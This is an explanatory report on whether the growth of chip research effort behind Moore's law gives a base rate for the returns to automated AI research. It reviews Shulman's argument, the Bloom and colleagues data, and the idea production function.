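# Semiconductor research effort and productivity as a base rate for automated AI research

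## What is the argument from chip research to AI research?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35 percent a year. The chip industry has kept close to that pace for decades, but only by putting more and more effort into research. Economists have measured both the improvement and the research effort, and some analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) use their figures to estimate what would happen under automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that human researchers and engineers do now. Better AI would then mean more and better researchers, which should speed up progress, but each further improvement would also be harder to find, which should slow it down. Analysts can use the chip record to guess which effect is larger.

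Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the argument in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said that over the period the economists studied, the computing a dollar buys rose about a million-fold, while the labour and investment behind the improvement rose 18-fold. A million-fold is about twenty doublings and 18-fold is a little over four, so each doubling of labour produced more than four doublings of computing per dollar.

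Shulman then supposed that computers did the researchers' work. Twice as many computers can run twice as many copies of an AI worker, and the copies can work on different design problems. An industry with a million times the computing could easily supply 18 times the staff. Each doubling of computing would roughly double the labour. The growing difficulty of research would offset only a small part of that increase, and the rest would make each doubling come sooner than the last. He added that computing must be able to replace every input the research needs, because any input it cannot replace eventually becomes the bottleneck.

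### Where the argument came from

The 18-fold figure comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Shulman was talking about a slightly different measure, computing operations per dollar. He had done an early version of the same analysis about ten years before the interview, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, using data mainly from Intel and other large chipmakers.

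In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, in online posts later collected as a book. Shulman contributed a guest post. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to turn the debate into a research problem about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability an AI gains when it uses its existing ability to get better algorithms, faster computers or more computers.

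Yudkowsky illustrated the problem with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its chain reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. A reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had given the same k on their own, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before anyone can reinvest it. An AI that rewrites its own code reinvests at once, whereas an AI that needs better chips has to wait for someone to build a factory.

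The report's historical evidence includes a short passage on Intel. The company put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into each generation of processors, but the processors' power doubled faster than the investment. A footnote credits Shulman with the observation that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it would if its staff had needed to grow in step with computing power.

Yudkowsky also worked through the crudest version of the feedback. Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and the researchers then run on computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, the one after it takes nine because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes four and a half, and speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He rightly did not believe this figure. The calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of the work, which Intel had been offsetting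 with extra staff and money. Shulman's version includes that difficulty to see whether progress would still accelerate.

### Why a past technology might serve as a base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened, or how it has usually gone, in similar past cases. Forecasters start from it before they consider what is special about the current case. Psychologists call this taking the outside view. Yudkowsky gives the example of Christmas shopping, where people's predictions of when they will finish are far too optimistic and the date they finished last year is a better guide.

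No one has yet observed AI systems doing all of AI research, so there is no direct track record to forecast from. Chips have a long record of both research effort and the resulting progress, which is less common than it might seem. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, quotes Bloom and colleagues on the cases they had to give up. One was the falling price of light. Electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and the economists could not construct a series that captured all the relevant research. Analysts rely on chips partly because the data are available, but one well-documented case is a weak basis for a base rate.

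Yudkowsky objected more generally that the outside view works for things that closely resemble their predecessors, and should work less well for a new thing that differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. One symptom is that people pick different predecessors. The futurist Ray Kurzweil picked Moore's law. Hanson picked the great economic transitions, such as farming and industry, and projected an economy that doubles every week to month. An online commenter picked beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which has come true.

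People who agree about the history of chips must still choose which pattern to extrapolate. When Yudkowsky questioned him in 2001, Kurzweil seemed to expect the usual doubling time to hold even with superhuman machines doing the research. Yudkowsky thought this reversed cause and effect, since engineers produce the trend and faster engineers should therefore speed it up. He cited the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned in 1976 that a pattern observed under one set of conditions may break when the conditions change, so forecasters should look for the relationships that underlie it. Shulman's argument follows this advice by extrapolating the relation between research and improvement instead of the trend over time, because that relation is more likely to survive a change in who does the research.

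The argument may need qualifying. Yudkowsky noted that Intel could have set its research budgets to meet the industry's expectations of Moore's law, in which case the smooth curve would hide much more uneven changes in difficulty. A fifty-year average can still be informative in that case, but it is a weaker guide to any particular period, including the next one.

### The idea production function

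Research effort is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire, not the number actually employed. Research productivity is the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. If chips improve at the same rate as before but with 18 times the effort, research productivity has fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level.

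The idea production function links the two. Erdil and colleagues trace this form of it to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, who used it for the productivity of a whole economy:

growth = constant × A^(-β) × S^λ

Here A is the level of the technology and S is research effort. The exponent β (beta) is how quickly further proportional improvement gets harder as the technology advances. The exponent λ (lambda) is how much the pace of progress immediately rises when research effort rises. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), β is positive because researchers find the easy ideas first, and λ is below 1 because some people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. With the paper's λ value of 0.75, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 68 percent instead of 100.

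Part of that shortfall may not apply to machines. The same work cites Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that around half of the apparent duplication is a fall in average ability, because the most gifted people enter research first and later recruits are less able. Copies of a single AI system would not become less able as their number grew. But they would still have to wait for one another, because some discoveries can only come after others. Yudkowsky thought it significant that Intel had not hired twice as many researchers and brought out new chips twice as fast.

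Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of research effort over the long run. If λ = 1 and β = 0.25, then each time the technology doubles, the same researchers make progress about 16 percent more slowly, and the industry needs about 19 percent more of them to restore the old pace. After four doublings, the technology is 16 times better and the industry needs twice its original research effort. So r is 4, which is near Shulman's figure for chips.

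### When the technology supplies its own researchers

In the chip industry's past, firms set research effort (S) by deciding how many researchers to pay, so better technology (A) did not automatically increase that effort. When research is automated, better technology also increases research effort. In the simplest case, doubling A doubles S.

With r = 4, as in the example above, each doubling of the technology makes research 16 percent less productive but doubles the research effort, so the pace rises by about 68 percent. If the first doubling took 24 months, the second would take about 14 and the third between eight and nine. If β is 1, r is also 1. Each doubling of the technology then doubles the effort but halves what a given effort achieves, so every doubling takes 24 months. If β is 2, r is one half. Each doubling then makes research four times as hard but only doubles the effort, so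 successive doublings take 24, 48 and 96 months, and progress keeps slowing but never stops.

That is why r = 1 is the dividing line, as k = 1 was in Fermi's pile. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use the same three cases in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and add that progress accelerates only while r stays above 1. A high r in the past does not guarantee that it will stay above 1. Shulman thought the chip figure had already fallen slightly as Moore's law neared its end, and he expected physical limits to eventually make further improvement impossible.

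Automation can cause a single jump in the speed of AI progress whatever the value of r. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that developers could soon run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. That alone would make progress much faster than it is today. Whether progress then kept accelerating would depend on which side of the dividing line r falls.

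A reader named Tim Tyler repeatedly objected to Yudkowsky that chip engineers have used computers for decades, so the loop should have closed long ago. Yudkowsky replied with a thought experiment in a blog post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*. It asks how much sooner or later the next chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had only the computers of 1998, or had the computers of 2018 in advance. The difference measures how much of the work the computers were doing. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman explained that computers have so far been able to do only a small portion of the tasks in the economy, and that extra computation is of little use when everything else stays the same. Historically, he said, a doubling of computing brought the computer industry about a fifth of a doubling in revenue. He expected that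 fraction to rise to one or more as AI learned to replace people in all kinds of work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the return to research, r, by how strongly improvements in AI raise research effort. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the product exceeds 1. If r is 4 but a doubling of the technology adds only a tenth of a doubling to research effort, the product is 0.4 and the acceleration doesn't sustain itself. So a million-fold gain in computing without an explosion is not evidence against a high r. For the same reason, we can predict little from a high r until AI does a large share of the research. The paper's rough calculation puts today's AI below the threshold.

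### What the inference needs

To get from Shulman's chip numbers to a forecast about AI, four things have to hold.

The argument depends on the million-fold and 18-fold figures being right, but research effort is an estimate, and Erdil and colleagues list several ways it can be wrong. An analyst can count too narrowly, including only the people at the frontier, whose numbers grow fast from a small base, or too broadly, including a whole discipline. Doubling spending may also not double the amount of useful work. Shulman, commenting on a draft of Yudkowsky's report, pointed out that Intel may rationally wait for other people's discoveries, and Intel's own accounts would not include the cost of those discoveries. Overstating the growth of effort makes the estimate of r too low, and vice versa.

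The argument also requires the returns to have come from researchers' labour. Chip progress needed fabs, the factories that make chips, and the machines inside them. Erdil and colleagues warn that a count of researchers can miss the contribution of better machines and scientific equipment. If equipment produced part of the million-fold gain, then AI researchers with no new equipment would get fewer than four doublings for each doubling of their number. Yudkowsky compared this with astronomy, where doubling the speed at which astronomers think would leave them "twice as frustrated about telescope time".

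The argument also requires the returns to research effort seen in chips to carry over to software. Shulman and Yudkowsky both expected the acceleration, if it came, to come mainly from software efficiency, the AI capability obtained from a given amount of computing power. Shulman's reason was that a better chip design helps only the chips made afterwards, while better software can run immediately on every chip already installed. By 2013, Yudkowsky no longer expected Moore's law to matter much, because waiting for a new generation of chips is such a slow investment. Analysts now call this scenario a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and so accelerate AI progress while the stock of chips stays fixed. The chip record bears on this scenario only by analogy, because it shows how research effort improved one technology, and the β of training algorithms could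 be quite different from the β of transistors.

Finally, the argument requires that no other input runs short. AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which use computing power, and in a software intelligence explosion there are no new chips to run them on. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers soon stop helping. An explosion would then require research to get easier as software improves, in which case a constant human workforce could have produced one without automation. Chan and colleagues add that progress could also be limited by training data, hard-to-automate tasks, and the time needed for training,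 since a large run can take three months or more.

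## How much did the research effort behind Moore's law grow?

Bloom and colleagues estimated research effort from 1971 to 2014 using company accounts, patent records and wage statistics. Different choices at several points could have given a growth figure far from 18-fold. For output, they assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout. Over 43 years, that is 21.5 doublings, or about a three-million-fold increase, so Shulman's round figure of a million-fold is roughly the right size.

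### From research budgets to researchers

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (*Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*, 2019) began with the annual research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment from around the world. They took most of the figures from Compustat, a database of company accounts, and filled a few gaps, such as those for Siemens and Samsung, from annual reports.

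Much of that money went to products other than chips. IBM also made computers and Toshiba made household appliances, and neither company's accounts separate out semiconductor research. The economists therefore estimated each company's semiconductor research spending by multiplying its research budget by the share of its patents in H01L, the international patent class for semiconductors. They smoothed that share over several years.

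Their "narrow" version treats every company this way, which understates Intel's chip research. In 1970, 75 percent of Intel's patents were in the semiconductor class, but by 2010 only 8 percent were, although Intel was still a chip company. Patents on processor design probably fall in other classes. The "broad" version therefore counts the whole research budget of specialised chip firms and applies the patent share only to conglomerates. In some versions the economists also halved the weight of conglomerates and of newer firms such as Micron and SK Hynix, because these firms' semiconductor patents may cover memory chips, or chips for televisions and cars, that have little to do with Moore's law.

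Finally, they divided each year's total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get research effort.

| Version | Growth in research effort, 1971–2014 | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Narrow | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% |
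| Intel only (narrow) | 347-fold | 13.6% |
| Intel and AMD (narrow) | 352-fold | 13.6% |

The baseline is presumably the broad version with conglomerates at full weight, since the table lists the other three combinations separately. The 2020 article by Bloom and colleagues has the same 18-fold headline figure as the 2017 working paper.

Giving conglomerates less weight makes estimated research effort grow faster. This is probably because conglomerates did much of the world's chip research in 1971 and a smaller share in 2014, so halving their weight reduces the starting figure proportionally more than the final one.

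### Why Intel's own figures are so much larger

In 1971 Intel was a young company with 0.4 percent of the research spending in the economists' total. Any firm that starts that small and ends up leading its industry will have grown enormously, and much of Intel's growth replaced work that other firms had been doing. The 347-fold figure therefore reflects the rise of one company, and the industry figure is the appropriate one for a base rate.

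The difference is large enough to change the forecast. A 347-fold rise is more than eight doublings of effort and an 18-fold rise is just over four, so treating Intel's growth as the whole industry's would roughly halve the estimated returns to research. Shulman's early version of the analysis relied on Intel, so it was open to this error.

Bloom and colleagues' own January 2017 draft had a milder form of the same problem. It reported a baseline increase of 78-fold, but it left out the chip research of AT&T, IBM, Toshiba and other conglomerates, and Intel made up 2.7 percent of its 1971 total. Unni Pillai, who had helped assemble the data, warned them that omitting such firms might overstate the growth slightly. After they added the conglomerates and weighted budgets by patents, the estimated increase fell to 18-fold.

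"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" acknowledges that its estimate could be wrong if the data omit a kind of spending in the early years that they include in later years. To limit this error, it includes firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor. But company accounts largely leave out research that governments and universities paid for, and the American military was an important early customer for chips. If public money paid for a larger share of chip research in 1971 than in 2014, the true increase was less than 18-fold and the returns to research were higher than the baseline implies.

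In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom et al. also discuss spillovers, such as an advance in materials science that helps chip designers. They argue that such help would raise measured research productivity, so it cannot explain the decline unless it was greater at the start of the period than at the end, and they know of no evidence that it was. This is a good answer to whether research productivity declined, but it is less reassuring for a forecast about AI. If some of the progress in chips came from other fields, chip researchers achieved less on their own than the figures suggest, and automating only their work would bring less progress.

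### Money converted into people

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by wages. The OECD points out that the result is not a headcount, because companies also spend research money on equipment and materials. Dividing by wages removes the effect of rising salaries. If a laboratory employs the same ten people for 40 years, its budget rises with their salaries, and an economist who looked only at the budget would conclude that its research had become less productive. The division also gives less weight to less able researchers, as long as employers pay them less.

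The estimated rise in research effort depends somewhat on the wage used to convert spending into effort. More people now go to university, so the average graduate may be less able than in 1971, and the pay of an equally able person may have risen faster than the average graduate's. When Bloom and colleagues added one percentage point a year to wage growth, their estimate of the annual fall in chip research productivity went from 6.8 to 5.8 percent, which corresponds to about a 12-fold rise in effort over 43 years. When they instead divided spending by national income per person, the estimate was 5.6 percent, or about an 11-fold rise.

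*U.S. Business R&D in Semiconductor-Related Industries* (Moris and Rhodes, 2024) gives actual employment figures from a government survey of companies with ten or more employees. In 2021, American makers of semiconductors and other electronic components had 93,000 research staff in the United States, including 80,000 researchers and research managers. Makers of chip machinery had another 14,000. These figures cover one country in one year, so they cannot test the 18-fold rise, but they do show how much the two kinds of measure can differ.

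The component makers spent $47.4 billion on research that year, or about $510,000 for each member of their research staff. Labour made up 66 percent of this, or about $335,000 per person, which is far more than a typical graduate earns. Dividing the budget by an average graduate's income would therefore give many more researchers than the companies employed. This doesn't affect the growth figure if the gap has stayed the same since 1971, but if chip engineers' pay has risen faster than that of other graduates, the method overstates how much research effort grew.

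The survey also indicates that the narrow version's 8-fold figure is probably too low. Companies classed about half of their semiconductor research spending as nanotechnology, which covers much of the work on smaller components, whereas the patent method assigned Intel a share of only 8 percent in 2010. A reasonable range for the whole industry is about 10-fold to 26-fold, or about 3.3 to 4.7 doublings.

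### Whether to count transistors

Bloom and colleagues chose the transistor count because it is the original and best-known form of Moore's law, but they mention computing per watt and the cost of computing as alternatives. They also note that if progress has slowed, their conclusion becomes stronger, since the industry would be getting less for its extra effort. But for a forecast of automated AI research, a slowdown would mean lower returns and so less reason to expect acceleration.

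They also ran a check that did not assume a constant pace, comparing the productivity of the American semiconductor industry from 1975 to 2011 (its output for a given quantity of labour, equipment and materials) with research spending five years earlier. Research productivity again fell, by about 4.5 percent a year with either of the alternative wage measures.

A user of computers cares about how much computing a given sum will buy, and a transistor count is only loosely tied to that. The economist Kenneth Flamm worked through the connection. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore’s Law*, starts from an identity:

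cost per transistor = cost of processing an area of silicon × area per transistor

Until the mid-1990s the industry introduced a new generation of manufacturing technology about every three years. Each generation made the smallest features 30 percent narrower, which halved the area of a transistor. The cost of processing silicon hardly rose over the long run, because manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, the discs on which they make chips. Shrinking alone therefore cut the cost of a transistor by about 21 percent a year. When new generations began to arrive every two years, the rate rose to almost 30 percent.

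The link between transistor density and cost later weakened. According to figures Intel gave its shareholders in 2015, the area of a transistor fell to about 1/25 of its 2002 level by 2014, but processing a given area of silicon became two and a half times as expensive, so the cost of a transistor fell only to a ninth. Moore's law implies six doublings in those 12 years, while Intel's figures imply that cost halved little more than three times. Flamm is somewhat suspicious of the figures because the area shrinks by exactly the same proportion in five successive generations, which looks more like a trend line than real averages.

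Smaller transistors also used to be faster. Chip designers raised the clock rate, the number of steps a processor takes each second, until about 2004, when they could no longer remove the heat cheaply enough. They then put several processors, called cores, on one chip, which speeds up a task only when programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time. In standard tests of Intel desktop processors, Flamm found that performance on general tasks rose 58 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, about 33 percent from late 2000 to 2004, and 17 percent from 2005 to 2016. Growth in performance on mathematical tasks slowed less, to about 25 percent a year.

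The decline in prices slowed even more abruptly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' quality-adjusted index of microprocessor prices fell by about half every year in the late 1990s, by 11 percent a year from 2007 to 2011, and by 3 percent a year from then until early 2015. Compounding the published rates gives more than 12 halvings in 20 years, which is faster than Moore's law, but less than one of those halvings came after 2007.

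Price indexes have weaknesses too. The bureau never fully explained its method, and prices depend on competition as well as technology. One study concluded that the quality-adjusted prices of Intel processors had kept falling at the old rate, but Flamm thought the study had probably left out chip characteristics that affect price. Prices of other products support Flamm's view. Memory chip prices fell by around 45 percent a year in the late 1970s, but Korean export prices for the main type were roughly flat from 2011 to 2016. The quality-adjusted price of having a wafer made by an outside manufacturer fell 16 percent in 2005 but only 8 percent in 2010.

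The physicist Richard Jones (not Charles Jones, the economist who co-wrote the study) also thinks that transistor count is the wrong measure. In *Eroom's law strikes again*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he used figures from a standard computing textbook, which put performance growth at 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, 23 percent for most of the following decade, and 9 percent from 2011 to 2014. At those rates, processor performance doubled about 14 times in 30 years, compared with the 15 doublings Moore's law would give.

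Whether progress is measured by transistors or performance makes little difference to the total over the whole period, but a great deal of difference to the last ten years. The constant 35 percent rate is close enough for estimating the average return to chip research since the 1970s. Estimating the return by 2014 requires a much lower rate of progress.

Jones also calculated how much research spending, after inflation, it took to double processing power, and found that the cost rose by about 18 percent a year. By the end of the period, he put the next doubling at more than $100 billion. The figure is large mainly because doublings had become so slow. When processing power grows 9 percent a year, a doubling takes eight years, and Intel alone spent $12 billion on research in 2015. Jones used yearly figures without smoothing and called the exercise "a bit crude".

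His graph also shows that research spending stopped growing around 2000 and did not pick up again until about 2010. Growth in computing power slowed soon after spending growth did, so some of the slowdown may have come from the pause in research effort's growth rather than from harder problems. The heat limit explains what happened in 2004 more directly, but the two explanations are difficult to separate with only one industry and one pause.

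### Does a single curve describe this research at all?

Jones had made a more basic criticism of an early draft in Soft Machines' *Physical limits and diminishing returns of innovation*. He accepted that returns were diminishing but called the attempt to quantify them "so crude as to be pretty much worthless". He objected that the economists never say what an idea is and define ideas only as proportional improvements in productivity, so they conclude that ideas have become harder to find because proportional improvements have become harder to achieve.

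Bloom and colleagues largely concede this. They call the definition a convenience and say that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The circularity matters for questions about ideas themselves. Forecasters of AI progress need to know how much effort another doubling takes, and the series measures that regardless of how an idea is defined.

He also argued that the difficulty came from physics rather than a shortage of ideas. As the parts of a transistor approach the size of atoms, more problems arise and each takes more work. He compared chips with steam engines, whose efficiency rose exponentially from about 1750 to 1850 and then slowed as engineers neared a limit set by thermodynamics. The growth figures are valid under either explanation. But a difficulty caused by the size of atoms may not arise in other technologies, so his objection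 matters for whether the chip record is a good guide to software.

He also objects that research done over many years feeds into a product, so no simple function should link this year's researchers to this year's progress. This is a serious problem over short periods but a minor one for a 43-year average, because if effort grows at a steady rate, shifting it by five years leaves the growth rate unchanged.

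His hardest point to answer is that the market sets the pace of innovation and companies then spend whatever it takes to keep up, as Yudkowsky suspected of Intel. On this view, the industry needed an 18-fold rise in effort to stay on schedule. That is still informative, since it is close to the definition of returns to research over the long run. But we can infer very little from it about what would have happened if the industry had suddenly hired twice as many people, because the industry never tried to go twice as fast.

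The closest thing to such an attempt came in the 1990s, when SEMATECH, an American research consortium, sponsored a shared timetable, or roadmap, so that the makers of lenses, materials, machines and software would have their parts of the next generation ready at the same time. The interval between generations fell from three years to two, and Flamm credits the coordination with speeding up the pace for more than a decade. If he is right, better organisation contributed to progress in a way that research spending does not measure. The change also suggests that the three-year pace had not been the fastest possible.

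Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on a draft that had given the increase as 25-fold, raises a different objection, that it is odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. Chips had become some 32 million times as dense, so it argues that no one should be surprised that the next doubling takes 25 times as many researchers as the first. The economists started from exponential growth because many models of economic growth assume that a constant number of researchers can produce it at a constant rate, and they wanted to test that assumption. But the comment's interpretation of the same facts is similar to Shulman's.

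### Research spending and chip progress since 2014

Spending has risen a great deal since Jones wrote, although he expected chip companies to stop paying for further progress. At the time, only Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC were still developing the most advanced generation of chips.

Chip companies worldwide spent $68.4 billion on research in 2020, according to figures from the market research firm IC Insights reported in Evertiq's *Industry R&D spending to rise 4% after 2020 record*. IC Insights forecast that spending would reach $89.3 billion in 2025, but it had already reached about $100 billion in 2023. That total is calculated from TechInsights' *Americas’ Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024), which reported that Intel spent $16.0 billion, or 16 percent of the total. The 20 largest companies alone spent nearly $99 billion in 2024, 17 percent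 more than the year before, according to TechSpot.

American semiconductor companies spent a record $76.8 billion on research in 2025, according to *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (LaRocca, 2026). TechInsights estimated that companies based in the Americas accounted for 62 percent of the world's research spending in 2023. If that share stayed about the same, the world spent roughly $124 billion in 2025, 1.8 times as much as in 2020. If graduate pay rose 4 percent a year over the same period, research effort grew by about half in five years, or 8 percent a year, slightly faster than its average from 1971 to 2014.

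These surveys cannot directly extend the older series because they cover different companies and do not adjust for patents, and growth between 2014 and 2020 has to be guessed. If effort kept growing at its old rate of 6.8 percent a year in that gap, it was about 40 times its 1971 level by 2025, though the true figure could easily be 30 or 50 times.

Some of the new spending also does little for Moore's law. Nvidia, which designs AI chips and spends heavily on software, raised its research budget by 47 percent in 2024, to $12.5 billion. Moris and Rhodes found that American component makers already classed $9.3 billion of their research as software in 2021. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reports that 228 listed Chinese chip firms spent 68 billion yuan, a little under $10 billion, on research in nine months, as American export controls pushed them to close the technology gap. Reproducing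 what TSMC can already do takes researchers but doesn't advance the frontier. A series that counts all this spending will make the returns to chip research look worse than they are.

Progress in chips is harder to follow after 2014. Intel's two-year cycle of manufacturing generations ended that year, and when Flamm wrote, the company did not expect its next generation of processors before late 2019. Between 2013 and 2016 the performance of Intel's desktop processors rose 17 percent a year on general tasks and about 24 percent on mathematical ones, doubling every three to four and a half years. Several chip designers complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper. Nvidia and AMD skipped one manufacturing generation and kept their graphics chips on the previous one for five years.

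Flamm's figures end in 2016 and mostly cover desktop processors and memory. AI developers mainly buy graphics chips and similar accelerators, which do very large numbers of simple calculations at once. The difficulty of dividing up a task held back desktop computers after 2004 but is a much smaller obstacle for these chips, so the computing an AI developer gets per dollar has probably improved faster since 2014 than the desktop record suggests.

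Market prices are a poor measure of technical progress in chips. LaRocca reports that global chip sales reached $795.6 billion in 2025 and that the industry's statistics body expects $1.5 trillion in 2026. When demand grows that quickly, sellers can keep much of the benefit of a better chip as profit, so a price index can understate technical progress.

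## What returns to research do the chip data imply?

The chip data imply that r, the returns to research, is about 5. Transistor density grew by 35 percent a year from 1971 to 2014 and research effort grew by 6.8 percent a year, and r is the first growth rate divided by the second.

The division works because density grew at a steady rate. In the idea production function, the growth rate is proportional to A^(-β) × S^λ, where A is the level of the technology and S is research effort. That rate stays the same from year to year only if the fall in A^(-β) exactly offsets the rise in S^λ. The first term falls at β times the growth rate of A, and the second rises at λ times the growth rate of S. Setting them equal gives

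β × growth of A = λ × growth of S

and therefore

r = λ/β = growth of A ÷ growth of S

Bloom and colleagues assume that λ is 1, meaning that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In that case β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2. Each time density doubled, the industry needed about 14 percent more researchers to keep up its pace.

Counting doublings gives the same answer. Density doubled 21.5 times in 43 years, while research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, so density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. This checks the arithmetic but wouldn't reveal errors in the data, since both methods use the same two series.

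The result depends on which research spending the economists count:

| Version of research effort | Growth, 1971–2014 | Doublings of effort | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8-fold | 3.00 | 7.2 |
| Narrow, conglomerates at half weight | 11-fold | 3.46 | 6.2 |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 4.17 | 5.2 |
| Broad, conglomerates at half weight | 26-fold | 4.70 | 4.6 |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 8.44 | 2.5 |

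Without the Intel row, which reflects the rise of one company, r is between 4.6 and 7.2. With the baseline spending and one of the alternative wage measures, r is about 6.

All of these figures are far above 1, the dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress. For r to equal 1, research effort would have had to grow as much as density did, about three-million-fold. No plausible error in the company accounts is large enough to hide that much growth. Getting r near 1 would require a different measure of progress, or evidence that something other than research effort produced most of the gain.

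### Why a study of diminishing returns supports the case for acceleration

Bloom and colleagues are known for showing that research is becoming less productive, and chips are their most famous example. The productivity of chip research fell by 6.8 percent a year, faster than the roughly 5 percent a year they found for the American economy as a whole. Citing their study in favour of accelerating progress may therefore seem odd.

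But the 6.8 percent is a decline per year, while β measures the decline per unit of progress. Chips went through five doublings a decade, so each doubling accounted for only a small part of the fall. Productivity in the whole economy grows by about 1.5 percent a year, so it takes almost half a century to double, and by the economists' estimates each doubling makes research more than ten times as hard. Their β is 3.4 for the economy and 0.2 for chips, the smallest positive value among the cases they studied.

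"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" attributes the rapid yearly decline in chip research productivity to the rapid growth of research, which used up the easier ideas sooner. So many industries use computers that demand for better chips kept rising, and it was worth paying for more research even as each researcher achieved less.

Shulman's argument depends on how much research productivity declines with each doubling of computing. If twice the computing can run twice as many AI researchers, each doubling supplies 100 percent more research effort. The chip industry needed only 14 percent more per doubling to keep its pace. If chip research had the economy's β, it would have needed more than 900 percent more.

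The economist Brad DeLong, who questioned exponential growth as a baseline in an Equitable Growth comment, also objected to saying that chip research had become "harder". By his figures, each researcher was adding more than a million times as many transistors to a given area as in the early 1970s, so the research has become harder only if progress is measured in percentage gains.

He is right about the word, but his objection does not weaken the estimate of r. His own round numbers, 25 doublings of density and a 25-fold rise in effort, give an r of 5.4. Percentage gains are also the natural measure for automated research, because the number of AI researchers would grow in proportion to available computing power.

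His point about units does matter when choosing what to count. Halving the width of a transistor's features takes two doublings of density, so measuring progress by width would give half as many doublings and an r of 2.6 from the same history. For Shulman's purpose, the right quantity is the number of AI workers that a given budget can run. Computing per dollar is the closest of the three measures to that, followed by density and then width.

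Using a different measure of output would not make research productivity constant. Bloom and colleagues reply to such suggestions that research effort in their cases doubles every 10 to 15 years. For productivity to have stayed constant, the technology's growth rate would have had to double just as often, and nothing they measured has accelerated like that.

### Why steady trends cannot reveal λ

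The chip trends determine the ratio r = λ/β, but not λ or β separately. An r of 5.1 could come from λ = 1 and β = 0.19, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.15, or λ = 0.5 and β = 0.10. In all three cases, an 18-fold rise in effort would have produced the same 43 years of steady growth.

When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with λ at 0.75, the estimated decline in the productivity of chip research went from 6.8 to 5.1 percent a year, and the halving time rose from 10 years to 14. In a 2018 presentation, they pointed out that the choice of λ doesn't affect how often an industry must double its research effort to keep growing at the same rate. For chips, that is about once a decade.

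The same problem arises in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation. It takes the ratio from published estimates because those are the most reliable, assumes a value for λ, and calculates the remaining parameter from the two. It then allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in the result.

The value of λ affects how quickly progress would accelerate, but not which side of the dividing line r falls on. Suppose that each doubling of computing doubles research effort. The pace of progress then rises by 75 percent with each doubling if λ is 1 and β is 0.19, but by only 32 percent if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.10.

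To measure λ on its own, economists would need a case where research effort suddenly jumped or collapsed while the technology stayed at about the same level. The only candidate in the chip data is the pause in spending growth after 2000, but it coincided with the heat limit on clock rates.

Bloom and colleagues give several reasons for setting λ to 1. Economists do not agree on its value, and some have suggested it could exceed 1 because researchers learn from one another. Bloom and colleagues also expect λ to be lower in the short run than in the long run. If an industry tried to double its research in a single year, many of the new people would duplicate existing work or be less suited to the job, but a gradual expansion would give the industry time to adjust. Setting λ to 1 is sensible for the history of chips, but it makes that history less useful for forecasting automated AI research,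 which could multiply the number of researchers within months.

### Yearly effort and accumulated effort

The calculation so far compares the growth of chips with the growth of yearly research effort. A second method uses all the research done to date. If λ is 1, adding up the idea production function over time gives

A^β = constant × total research effort to date

Each doubling of the total then doubles A^β, so A doubles 1/β times, which is again r. If yearly effort has grown at a constant rate for a long time, the total grows at that rate too and the two methods agree. They differ when the growth rate of effort changes, because the total's growth rate adjusts slowly. The second method still gives the right answer as long as β has not changed.

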